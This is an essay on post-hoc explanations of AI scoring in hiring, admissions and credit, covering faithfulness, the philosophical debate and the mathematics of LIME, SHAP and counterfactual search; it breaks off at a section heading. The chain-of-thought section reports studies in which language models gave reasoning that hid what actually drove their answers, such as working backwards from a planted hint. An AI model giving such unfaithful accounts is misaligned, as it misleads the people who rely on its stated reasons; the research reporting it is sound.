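# Post-hoc Explanations of AI Selection Decisions: Faithfulness and Use in Human Review

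## What a post-hoc explanation of a selection decision is

A selection decision picks some applicants or proposals over others, as when an employer chooses whom to interview, a university admits students, a funder awards grants or a lender grants credit. Many of these organisations now use an AI model to score or rank applications, and many of the products on sale attach a reason to the score, such as a highlighted line of the CV or a short paragraph on strengths and gaps. That reason is a post-hoc explanation if a separate step produces it, either after the model's output or from outside the model.

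The reason given for a score can therefore differ from what produced it. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, describe the usual arrangement as two distinct systems, one that makes the prediction and another that generates explanations of it. They find it ironic that the remedy for a complex model is to add another complex method.

### One application, from file to rejection

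The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes what happens to a typical job application in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). The applicant sends a CV or answers a chatbot's questions. The employer's system searches the application for certain words, skills or qualifications, then scores, ranks or filters it. An applicant with a high score may get an interview, while one who scores below a set threshold can be rejected before any recruiter opens the application.

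If a recruiter does look, the score is usually the first thing on the screen. The job site Indeed, for example, gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100 and a written candidate summary. The reviewer, meaning the person who sees the model's recommendation and may accept or overrule it, then decides. Reviewers vary in how much they actually decide. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the case of a manager whose tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, may read some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator counts those red rejections as automated decisions, even if a person submitted them. Its findings rest on evidence from more than 30 employers. According to ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, they all volunteered, so employers with the worst practices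 may be missing from the sample.

A rejected applicant may ask how the employer reached the decision and, if no person was really involved, ask for a person to review it. The answer the employer can give depends on what the tool supplied. In early 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested two hiring platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and published the results as *Humanless Resources?*. Manatal gave one test candidate for a technologist post a 23% match and wrote in its summary that the candidate "lacks experience in key areas like sysadmin and project management". Talenteria gave a candidate for a legal post 7 out of 10. Its summary put the candidate's relevant experience at under three years, when seven years would have earned a higher score.

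Both summaries sound like reasons, yet neither platform explained how it turned the contents of a CV into a number. When the group sent one CV to ten identical listings for the legal post, Talenteria's scores ran from 5.5 to 7.23. A summary that cites only the CV cannot account for that spread, because the CV never changed. (The group used free trial versions, and Talenteria has since updated its models.)

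Selection decisions have high stakes because they change what a person can do next. The Alan Turing Institute workbook *Explaining Decisions Made With AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021) defines a "similarly significant effect" as one that affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or opportunities as much as a change in legal status would. Its examples are decisions about welfare and loans. A rejected job application can easily have such an effect too.

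Places are usually limited as well. ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. The company must reject about 9,900 of them however good its scoring is, and if it corrects an error in one applicant's favour, someone else loses a place. Credit is a partial exception, since a lender can approve everyone who meets its threshold. Where the number of places is fixed, an explanation of a single file is incomplete, because the applicant who came 101st was rejected because of 100 other people's scores as well as her own.

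### Models a person can follow

Suppose Dana applies for a job as a data analyst and needs 70 points to get an interview. The employer gives 6 points for each year of relevant experience, 20 for a related degree, 10 for a professional certificate and up to 40 for a skills test. Dana has three years of experience (18 points), the degree (20), no certificate, and 25 points from the test. She scores 63, so she doesn't get an interview. Anyone with the points table and her file can check the sum. They can also work out that the certificate would have raised her score to 73, while another year of experience would have raised it only to 69.

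The table is an interpretable model, meaning it is simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation. The sum is the reason for the decision, so no second step is needed to explain it.

Suppose the employer uses a neural network instead. In the recruitment exercise in Leslie and Briggs's workbook, a company with some 6,000 past applications to learn from faces this choice. In a linear model, the output changes at a constant rate as an input changes. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted nodes, and training adjusts the weights until the predictions come close to the known answers. The inputs interact in combinations that people cannot make sense of. Suppose the network also gives Dana 63. Nobody can learn why by redoing the calculation, so the employer runs another procedure to obtain a reason.

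The two sorts of model are less distinct than they look in the example. Leslie and Briggs note that a linear model with 20 or 30 inputs is already hard to follow. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) mention the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's case for using interpretable models in the first place, but warn that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified. For example, researchers treated attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights some words more than others, as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on it.

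### Three forms of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the score. Dana's might read: "Compared with the average applicant, your experience took off 9 points, the missing certificate took off 5 and your test result added 4." If the average applicant scored 73, these shares bring her score to 63. One way to get the shares is to fit a surrogate model and read off its weights. A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the complex one, often only for applicants much like Dana.

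A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have changed the decision, such as "With two more years of relevant experience, you would have reached the interview stage." Software can find one by altering the application and rerunning the model until the decision changes. Several counterfactuals are often true of the same case, so somebody has to choose which one Dana receives.

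A self-explanation is a language model's own statement of the reasons for its answer. If a language model had scored the file, it might have written, "Dana has sound technical skills but lacks the depth of experience this role demands." Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, note that a language model can also give its reasons as a list of important words or as a counterfactual. A recruiter may therefore see two sentences that look the same, one reporting measurements that a program took by changing the inputs and the other based only on the model's own text.

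### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Many language models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so this text is not post-hoc in timing. The text can also affect the answer, because the model takes it as input. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning.

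A chain of thought can omit factors that influenced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the chain of thought and a direct one that bypasses it. Suppose Dana's CV has a fourteen-month gap that pushes the model towards rejection by the direct route, while the chain of thought discusses only her experience. The gap is then an unverbalized influence, a factor that shifts the decision but doesn't appear in the stated reasons.

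*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of this sort. In one, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation ending in 4, but an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. Barez and colleagues require that the answer depend on the steps in the chain of thought and that no critical cause be missing, but not that every internal computation be recorded. They also want the reasoning to be sound, though less strictly, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. They still recommend chains of thought for communication and monitoring.

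Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an omission may only make the text incomplete, because any short narrative has to compress a vast calculation. They had models answer the same questions many times. When a hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, one small model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 tries. For hints in metadata or visual markers, extra tries made little difference. So compression seems to account for some omissions but not others. But a recruiter reads only one text, and Dana doesn't get the omitted reason whether or not compression explains the omission.

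The recruiter may not see the chain of thought. Reasoning models separate their thinking text from the answer shown to users, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the two differed in faithfulness in 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had swayed the answer. The rate ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across 12 open-weight models. The study used exam questions with planted hints, so the figure is not an estimate for hiring.

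### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often fail to distinguish the two. An explanation is useful if it improves performance on a stated task, such as catching wrong recommendations.

Dana's case shows how all three can differ. Suppose the network marked her down for the fourteen-month gap, that the gap was parental leave, and that the employer would never knowingly hold this against anyone. The rejection is then a mistake. A complete printout of the network's arithmetic would be faithful, but it would neither convince nor help a recruiter. The explanation that she "lacks the depth of experience this role demands" is plausible but false, and it makes the recruiter more comfortable with the wrong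 result.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe an invented system whose explanations are useful but neither faithful nor persuasive. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. In Dana's case, it highlights the commas in her application. The recruiter finds this absurd, rereads the file and invites her to interview. The commas had nothing to do with her score, but highlighting them led the recruiter to catch the error. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better decisions by the people using an explanation are no evidence that the explanation is faithful.

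The three properties also call for different tests. Researchers can count the errors reviewers catch and ask readers what they find convincing. Faithfulness is harder to test, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people cannot judge faithfulness by reading the explanation. Researchers rely on indirect tests, whose results vary with the task and the model, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem. Some papers also call a text faithful when it sticks to the user's input, a separate sense that *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns against confusing with this one. A summary could be faithful in that sense, with every fact in Dana's CV right, and still misreport why she scored 63.

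### Who reads the explanation

A reviewer with many files to review needs to know whether a given recommendation is wrong. A fluently written explanation can encourage overreliance, which means following a wrong recommendation. Even a rough explanation can be useful if it points the reviewer to something in the file that they can check.

An auditor, such as a compliance officer, regulator or outside tester, looks for patterns across many decisions and depends far more on faithfulness. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells a rejected borrower she would have been approved with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan. This is true, but the bank withholds a shorter counterfactual that the auditor needs, which is that she would have been approved if she had been a man.

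The applicant wants something to correct, contest or act on. A list of the top 100 factors is little help to the applicant in another of Martens and colleagues' examples, who needed only $200 more income to get the credit. Applicants also tend to get their reasons through someone else. In Leslie and Briggs's exercise, the hiring manager receives the system's output and must make sure an accurate explanation reaches the applicant. If the manager believes a false reason, it can end up in the rejection email.

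Critics hold that post-hoc explanations misrepresent how the decision was made, because a separate step produces them and nothing guarantees that they match the model. They add that a convincing but false reason can do more harm than no reason, because it gives everyone involved what Martens and colleagues call an "illusion of accountability".

Defenders of post-hoc explanations reply that a person can check, correct or contest a decision without a full account of the model's workings. They argue that any explanation of a complex model is an approximation and need only be faithful enough for its purpose.

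## Philosophical arguments for and against post-hoc explanations

Defenders and critics of post-hoc explanations both accept that such an explanation is simpler than the model it explains. They disagree about whether that makes it false and whether a false explanation can still be worth having.

### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

The best-known argument against post-hoc explanations comes from Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin argues that an explanation which reproduced everything a model computes would be the model itself, so anyone who could follow the explanation could follow the model and would not need the explanation. Organisations use post-hoc explanations because people cannot follow the model. The explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere, and Rudin concludes that "Explanations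 must be wrong."

Rudin also argues that a surrogate that agrees with the original model on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a person given one explanation cannot tell whether the case is among that 10%. She concludes that this person can trust neither the explanation nor the original model.

Rudin's argument shows that a readable explanation of an unreadable model leaves something out, but not that what remains is false. Suppose a program adds a certificate to Dana's application and reruns the neural network, and her score rises from 63 to 71. The statement "With the certificate, you would have scored 71" is exactly true of the network, though far simpler than the network itself. Rudin treats an explanation as a replacement for the whole model. That suits a surrogate, which makes a prediction for every applicant and can get some wrong, but a counterfactual like Dana's makes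 a claim about only one applicant. The step from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the model is even weaker, because a lender can check a model's predictions against repayment records without any explanation.

An incomplete explanation misleads when the reader assumes something false about what it leaves out. Rudin gives the example of saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image a network relied on. For one photo of a dog, the map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Someone who sees only the husky map will probably think that the network recognised a dog, though the map shows only which parts of the photo it used. A true statement can mislead in the same way. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank told a woman that she needed a higher income but did not mention her sex. So Rudin's conclusion needs an extra premise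 about what the reader will assume and who chose what to leave out.

Rudin's stronger argument, which doesn't depend on incompleteness, is that two models can give the same outputs while using different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica's model relied on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of relying on it too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. By the same logic, a vendor that finds its explanations agree with its scores 95% of the time hasn't yet shown that they identify the inputs its model uses.

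She also describes a difficulty in reviewing scores. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to account for it themselves, and many may not know this. Similarly, a recruiter who learns that Dana's fourteen-month gap was parental leave can't tell how much to raise Dana's score unless she knows whether the network lowered it for the gap. She could look this up in a points table, but with a network she would have to rerun the file without the gap, if her software allows it, and that would itself be a post-hoc explanation.

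### Interpretable models and what they cost

Rudin proposes using an interpretable model from the start. Her main example is a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. On data from Broward County in Florida, this model was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Anyone who reads the rules can also see that being male counts against a young defendant, and can object to that.

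The length of the COMPAS form also makes errors more likely. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error.

Rudin calls it a myth that simple models predict less well, at least for data that come in meaningful columns such as age, income or years of experience. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more from being able to understand the results, which let them correct errors in the data and drop false assumptions.

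The argument on the other side is mathematical. Interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can't outperform the best model overall and may do worse. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, report this argument along with Rudin's answer that when many different models do about equally well on a task, at least one of them is probably interpretable. The mathematical argument doesn't establish how large any gap is, and Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, notes that studies measuring both accuracy and interpretability have found no clear trade-off.

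A total error count can also hide who bears the errors. Babic and Cohen invented data for 150 law school applicants, each with an undergraduate grade average and a score on the LSAT, the US law school admission test. A linear model made nine errors, wrongly admitting eight applicants and rejecting one who deserved a place. A small neural network made six errors, wrongly admitting four applicants and rejecting two who deserved a place. The linear model, which is interpretable, was therefore slightly better for deserving applicants, even though it made more errors overall. Since the data are invented, the example shows only that "more accurate" can mean different things to the school and to the applicant.

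Rudin concedes that interpretable models also take more expertise and computation to build, and that companies which charge for each prediction have little reason to sell a rule that fits on a card. She considers banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable one exists. She also considers a milder rule requiring organisations to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. Babic and Cohen do not propose a general ban because they worry about holding back new technology. They would make the interpretable model the default and ask anyone who wants to use an opaque one to justify it with evidence. For organ allocation and criminal justice, they would accept some loss of accuracy in order to use an interpretable model.

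All of this works best when the application is already a row of numbers, as it often is in credit, but CVs, cover letters and grant proposals are text. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions), so Rudin's choice is no longer available in many fields. Leonelli instead proposes splitting the work between a language model and a Bayesian network, a chart of variables linked by stated probabilities. In an example about welfare benefits, the language model reads the claimant's documents and proposes values for employment status, income, residency and contributions. The network then does the reasoning and sends back any values that don't fit together. An official or a claimant can inspect the chart and challenge a particular link.

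Leonelli admits that the translation from text to variables is unsolved, and in hiring, most of the problems could arise at that step. Suppose a language model fills in the employer's points table for Dana and leaves out two years of freelance work. The table will correctly show that she got 18 points for three years of experience, but not why the model counted three years instead of five. Dana could still spot the mistake in the table, which she couldn't do if she saw only her total score of 63.

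### The reason that moved a decision and the reason that would justify it

Babic and Cohen's objection to post-hoc explanations rests on the philosophical distinction between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what actually led someone to make a decision, while a normative reason would justify the decision whether or not it motivated anyone.

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, give an example of a reason that justifies a decision but doesn't explain why it was made. A manager rejects a proposal to improve the organisation's technical infrastructure and cites the budget, but is really worried about how the change would affect their own role. A lack of money is a good reason to reject a proposal, so the answer justifies the decision. But if the staff find the money, the manager will still say no.

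Babic and Cohen argue that a rejected applicant is in the same position as those staff. She wants to know what to change before she applies again, so she needs the actual reason for the decision. LIME, a widely used program that fits a small linear surrogate around a single application, looks for a simple rule that would have given the same result and reports it whether or not the model used anything like it. Babic and Cohen therefore call such explanations "insincere-by-design", though they don't mean that the software intends to deceive anyone. In an earlier article with two colleagues, they said that readers get only "ersatz" understanding, because they feel that they understand the model but understand only the surrogate.

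In the imaginary law school example, this could hurt an applicant. The neural network separates admitted from rejected applicants along a curve. The explanation is a straight line that fits the curve well around an LSAT score of 165. An applicant with a score of 175 who relies on the line will think she needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires at least 3.4.

In practice, as Babic and Cohen acknowledge, LIME would fit a new line for each applicant, close to that applicant's own scores. They think this makes matters worse, because two rejected applicants who compare letters may find that the school gave them different rules, and that the rule in one letter would have admitted the other applicant. But a local explanation doesn't have to hold for other applicants. The slope of a curve changes from place to place, so two different lines can both be accurate near the files they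 describe. The school is insincere only if it presents either line as its actual rule. Babic and Cohen write an honest version of the letter, in which the school calls the formula its "best simplifying guess". That version is less useful, however, because it can guide someone who expects to gain a point or two on the test but not someone who plans a bigger change.

Babic and Cohen also compare the software to a court clerk. A prisoner asks why the judge refused parole. The clerk looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had a high-school equivalency diploma, and tells the prisoner that not having one was the reason. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, the clerk's data would have supported not wearing one as the reason equally well.

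This comparison is only partly fair. The clerk can only look at past decisions, whereas LIME feeds altered applications to the model and records how the score changes. That is like asking the judge to decide the same case again with only the T-shirt changed. If the model doesn't use a detail, changing it won't move the score. The clerk is more like ProPublica, which had only recorded COMPAS scores to work with, or a language model that is given a CV and a rejection and writes a paragraph connecting them. Nicholson Price, who reviewed the article in 2025 for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, extends the objection to chatbots. Users can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, but they have no particular reason to trust its explanation.

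The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield rejects the demand that explanations be sincere. Babic and Cohen discuss her example of a bank that turns down a borrower on the advice of a model it can't interpret. In Hadfield's view, the bank may cite any legitimate reason that the borrower's file supports, such as a low credit score or a short work history. She argues that the bank owes the borrower a decision that follows the community's rules, and that those reasons show it made one.

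Babic and Cohen reply with a judge whose racism leads to harsher sentences for Black defendants. Each time, the judge cites the defendant's lack of remorse, which is a legitimate consideration, but never cites it against white defendants. Nobody could detect this from a single judgment. An employer that wrote "limited depth of experience" to every applicant with a career break could pass Hadfield's test in each letter and still be penalising people for having children. The stated reason would serve that employer as the budget served the manager.­

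### The critics' turn to justification

Babic and Cohen (2023) thought that software could fairly be required to give sincere reasons. The law accepts the reasons judges write down because judges can't always know what moved them, but an interpretable model's reasons can be found in its calculation. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) instead argue that motivating reasons can't be obtained from large models of text, images or health records, and that interpretable replacements are hard to build for such data. They conclude that people should justify the decisions these models produce. They compare this to an appeal court, which checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and doesn't usually investigate what else might have moved the judge. They apply the idea to hiring, loans and medicine.

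Babic and colleagues still think that LIME and similar programs supply neither kind of reason, because fitting a line to a model's outputs has nothing to do with working out what is fair. They want people to provide the justification, and to examine the pattern of outcomes as well as the stated criterion. Examining the pattern addresses the case of the racist judge, whose sentences would look wrong when compared side by side.

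They also argue that understanding a model isn't enough. A transparent algorithm for allocating donor organs could weigh all the right factors and then lower a patient's chances if he drives a red sports car. Nobody should accept that algorithm, even though everyone can see how it works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, similarly argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a reliable scientific model describes only the model, and that it takes separate evidence to show that the world works the same way. Even if an attribution correctly shows that Dana lost 9 points for short experience, more experience wouldn't necessarily make her better at the job.

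Justification alone is not enough, because the manager who blamed the budget also had a good justification. An employer and a regulator can decide whether experience is an acceptable criterion without knowing how the model used it, but Dana needs to know how the model used it to decide what to do next year. If the network marked her down for the gap, a sound argument in favour of experience will lead her to get more of it, and she may be rejected again for the same gap. The 2023 objection still applies in her case, even if nobody can now build a model that would meet it.

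### The defence of inexact explanations

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations don't replicate a model's reasoning. But they argue that doctors need explanations to predict how the system will behave, reach correct diagnoses and justify the final decision. In their view, an inexact explanation can be worth having because it can make doctors better at these tasks.

Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when the input changed. A recruiter who could do this would know which facts in a file the score depends on, and so which to check. Buijsman cites the same study among several in which explanations did little or nothing to improve people's reliance on the system or their overall performance, and mentions others in which explanations didn't help people predict the system's output.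 Both descriptions of Wang and Yin's study could be right, because someone can learn to predict a model's output without learning when it is wrong. On diagnosis, Hatherley and colleagues rely mainly on a radiology experiment in which explanations made doctors working with AI more accurate.

The philosopher Andrés Páez gives a reason why inexact explanations might help. Models, idealisations and thought experiments contribute to scientific understanding "despite being literally false representations of their objects". For example, a student calculating how fast a stone falls may assume there is no air resistance. The assumption is false, but her answer will be nearly right.

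The student also knows what she left out, and she knows not to use the formula for a feather. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, sets a similar requirement. Oh argues that a complete and true account of a deep neural network would be too complex for anyone to use, so a usable account has to simplify. Such an account can still give understanding, Oh argues, if it acknowledges that it is an approximation and researchers test it against evidence. Oh defends only scientific uses, assumes that researchers have access to the model, and leaves out generative models. A recruiter who reads "lacks the depth of experience this role demands" has no error margin, no list of omissions and usually no access to the model, so Páez's point gives her little reason to rely on the sentence.

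Hatherley and colleagues make a modest claim about justification. They grant that an explanation may be unable to justify the model's output, but say that it can give a doctor evidence for her own decision, especially alongside information about how the system was designed, how reliable it is and where it tends to fail. Much of the justification then comes from the reliability figures. The explanation adds information specific to the case. For example, if it says that Dana has three years of experience, the recruiter can check this against her CV.

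Whether the stated reason is the recruiter's own depends on what she does next. Suppose she reads the whole file, decides for herself that Dana has too little experience, and would have rejected her without the score. Experience is then the motivating reason for the rejection, even if the network's score depended on the gap, and the recruiter can sincerely give it in the letter. But if she would have invited Dana to interview had the score been 75, the score also influenced her, and the letter leaves that out. A recruiter may find it hard to know which of these is true of her.

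### The comparison with human experts

Human experts also give reasons that differ from the ones behind their decisions. Hatherley and colleagues point out that we rely on these experts anyway, even in medicine, and that human explanations can also be biased and encourage overconfidence. They see no reason to hold software to a higher standard.

Babic and Cohen replied in 2023 that we excuse people because they can't do better, while an employer could often choose an interpretable model. This argument is stronger for a credit score than for a tool that reads essays. Buijsman also replied that a person's stated reason may be imperfect, but other people can judge it and decide whether they agree. Buijsman thinks that people probably give each other reasons because doing so improves decisions.

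Colleagues can dispute a reason such as "Three years is too little for this job" whether a manager or a machine wrote it, but refuting it has different effects. If Dana convinces a manager that her freelance years count, and experience was the manager's real reason, the manager should change the decision. If experience wasn't the real reason, the manager has to find another one in front of colleagues, which is at least awkward. If Dana refutes a machine-written explanation that had no part in producing her score, the score stays the same. A reviewer can overrule the score, but still won't know what it was based on.

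Having to write reasons may also improve the decision itself. Babic and colleagues mention a grant reviewer who must explain her verdict in writing. Others can then scrutinise what she wrote, and the task can make her stop and think before she decides. If software drafts the explanation, the funder can still scrutinise it, but the reviewer may never have stopped to think. So although people often misreport their reasons, this doesn't show that a machine-written explanation can serve the same purposes as their own.

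### From medicine to selection

Hatherley and colleagues wrote about medicine, and their defence of post-hoc explanations depends on being able to check whether decisions were right, which is often possible in medicine. For example, a biopsy or a later scan can show whether a radiologist was right to follow the AI. A hospital can therefore compare how many mistakes doctors make with and without explanations. If explanations reduce the mistakes, the hospital has a good reason to keep them, whatever they leave out about the model.

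An employer rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. The company in ICO's findings can watch the work of the 100 people it hired, so it will discover some bad hires but almost none of its mistaken rejections. If an explanation makes recruiters more comfortable about rejecting people like Dana, the company's performance records won't show it. Lenders have the same problem, since they see repayments only from the people they approved.

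It can also be unclear what the right answer would have been. Buijsman notes that accuracy is hard to determine in social and evaluative settings, partly because the system's output changes what happens afterwards. Babic and Cohen doubt that "admissibility" to law school is a real, measurable aptitude. How well a class does can depend on the mix of people in it, so an applicant might be a good choice for one class and a poor one for another, whereas whether a patient has a lung lesion doesn't depend on the other patients.

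The contrast between medicine and selection is a matter of degree. Doctors don't follow up every patient they send home, and treatment can hide whether a diagnosis was correct. An employer could interview and hire a few randomly chosen people from below the threshold, and a funder could check whether proposals it rejected succeeded with other funding. Errors of fact are easier to check. If the explanation says that Dana has no certificate but her file contains one, the recruiter can see the mistake immediately. I expect the medical defence to carry over best to such factual errors, and worst to judgements such as "lacks depth", where nobody will learn who was right.

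Buijsman suggests avoiding the problem by arranging the work so that a person can explain the final decision without mentioning the model. At one health insurer, a system automatically pays claims that score above a threshold. An employee judges the rest without the AI's help, so every refusal has a human reason. A lender could copy this, but it works less well where places are limited. If the model has already filled 80 of an employer's 100 posts, a recruiter can honestly explain why she ranked Dana below the other applicants she reviewed, but she can't explain why only 20 posts were left without mentioning the model.

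## Mathematical results and tests on feature attributions and counterfactuals

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search are the best-known ways to explain a single score. All three rerun the model on altered versions of the application, but they make different alterations and summarise the results differently. They can therefore give one applicant three different explanations even when each is calculated correctly.

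A very small model makes this easy to check, because anyone can compare the software's explanations with the model's actual rule. Suppose the model gives an applicant 100 if he has a strong reference and has passed a test, and 0 otherwise. Omar has neither, so he scores 0.

### How LIME fits a surrogate

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain a single prediction from any model without looking inside it. LIME recodes the case as a set of on/off switches. For a cover letter, each switch keeps or removes a word. Omar's case has two switches, one for a strong reference and one for a pass on the test. LIME flips switches at random to make altered copies, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a linear formula to the scores by minimising the weighted sum of squared errors, and the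 slopes of that formula are the explanation.

Of the four versions of Omar, only the one with both a strong reference and a passed test scores 100. The other three score 0. If all four count equally, the best linear formula is −25, plus 50 for a strong reference, plus 50 for a passed test. The slope for a strong reference is 50 because the two versions with one average 50, while the two without one average 0.

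Now suppose that each changed feature multiplies a version's weight by 0.25. The real Omar has a weight of 1, each version with one change has 0.25, and the version with both changes, the only one that scores 100, has 0.0625. Because that version now has so little weight, the slopes fall to 20. With a multiplier of 0.01, they would fall to about 1.

All these slopes are correct, because LIME is meant to give only the best linear fit for a given set of weights. But the equally weighted formula predicts 25 for Omar with a strong reference and no pass, while the model would give him 0. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest estimating how well the formula fits and showing the user the result. The equally weighted formula is wrong by 25 points for every version of Omar, so a recruiter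 who saw this error would have reason not to rely on it.

LIME also limits how many inputs the formula can include, to keep it readable. If the limit were one, the formula could include either the reference or the test, but the model would provide no basis for choosing between them.

### How SHAP divides a score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players and divides among them the difference between the applicant's score and a base value, which is the model's average score when nothing is known about the applicant.

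The calculation starts from a baseline applicant and replaces the baseline's details with the real applicant's, one at a time, recording how far the score moves at each step. The order can matter, so the method averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

Here F is the set of all inputs, and f(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have the baseline's. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before input i.

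A baseline applicant has both the reference and the test pass, and scores 100. Removing the reference first drops the score from 100 to 0, and removing the pass then changes nothing. If the pass is removed first, it accounts for the whole drop. Averaging the two orders gives −50 for each feature, which together make up the 100-point gap between Omar and the baseline.

With a baseline applicant who has only the pass, the score starts at 0 and stays at 0 at every step, so both Shapley values are 0.

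SHAP usually averages over many applicants. If 40% of the pool have both items, the base value is 40 and Omar gets −20 for each. So his values can be −50, −20 or 0 under the same model, depending on which applicants the software compares him with.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The inputs' shares and the base value add up to the score. A missing input gets no share. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share doesn't fall. The theorem identifies one way to divide the gap between the base value and the score, but it doesn't show that dividing the gap helps Omar more than advice on what to change.

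They also showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights. These weights are infinite for the applicant and the baseline, so the formula must match the model's scores for both exactly. For Omar, the formula is a straight line from 0 to 100 that gives each item 50 points. It is wrong by 50 points for both versions in between.

Software also needs a rule for replacing details it treats as unknown. Suppose a model scores applicants 100 for a passed test and ignores references, and half the pool have both while the other half have neither. The software can fill the gap with the details of applicants who resemble Omar in what is known. Learning that Omar lacks a reference then lowers his expected score from 50 to 0, and the reference gets a share of −25 although the model never uses it. The software can instead treat the inputs as independent,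 as Lundberg and Lee suggest for easier calculation. The reference then correctly gets 0, but the calculation includes scores for people with a reference and no pass, who don't exist in this pool. An auditor who finds a share for sex or race therefore needs to know which method the software used.

### How a counterfactual search works

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people the smallest change that would have given them a different result. Their search keeps the model fixed and adjusts the application until it minimises

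$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

where x is the real application, x′ is the altered one, y′ is the score to reach and d measures how far apart the two applications are. The program increases λ, the penalty for missing the target, until the altered application scores close enough to it. Starting again from different random values can produce several counterfactuals for the same person.

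Suppose Omar's target is 100 and each changed feature adds 1 to the distance. The loss is 10,000λ if his application is unchanged, 10,000λ + 1 after one change, and 2 after both. Once λ exceeds 0.0002, changing both features gives the lowest loss. This is also the only counterfactual, since neither change has any effect by itself. A program that tried one change at a time and stopped if none helped would miss it.

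The choice of distance can matter a lot. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance test score and race. They searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, some counterfactuals had earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Grades vary over a much narrower range than test scores, so even an impossible change in grades counted as small. Wachter and colleagues got sensible results by dividing each change by how much that input typically varies, and by using a distance that favours changing few inputs.

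For two Black students in the example, the resulting counterfactual was a higher test score and being white, which shows that their predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for three white students included only the test score, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this doesn't show race was irrelevant to their predictions. The warning also applies to the two-condition model. If an applicant has passed the test but lacks a strong reference, her counterfactual will include only the reference, even though a strong reference wouldn't help her if she hadn't passed the test.

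### Three rules that produce the same explanation

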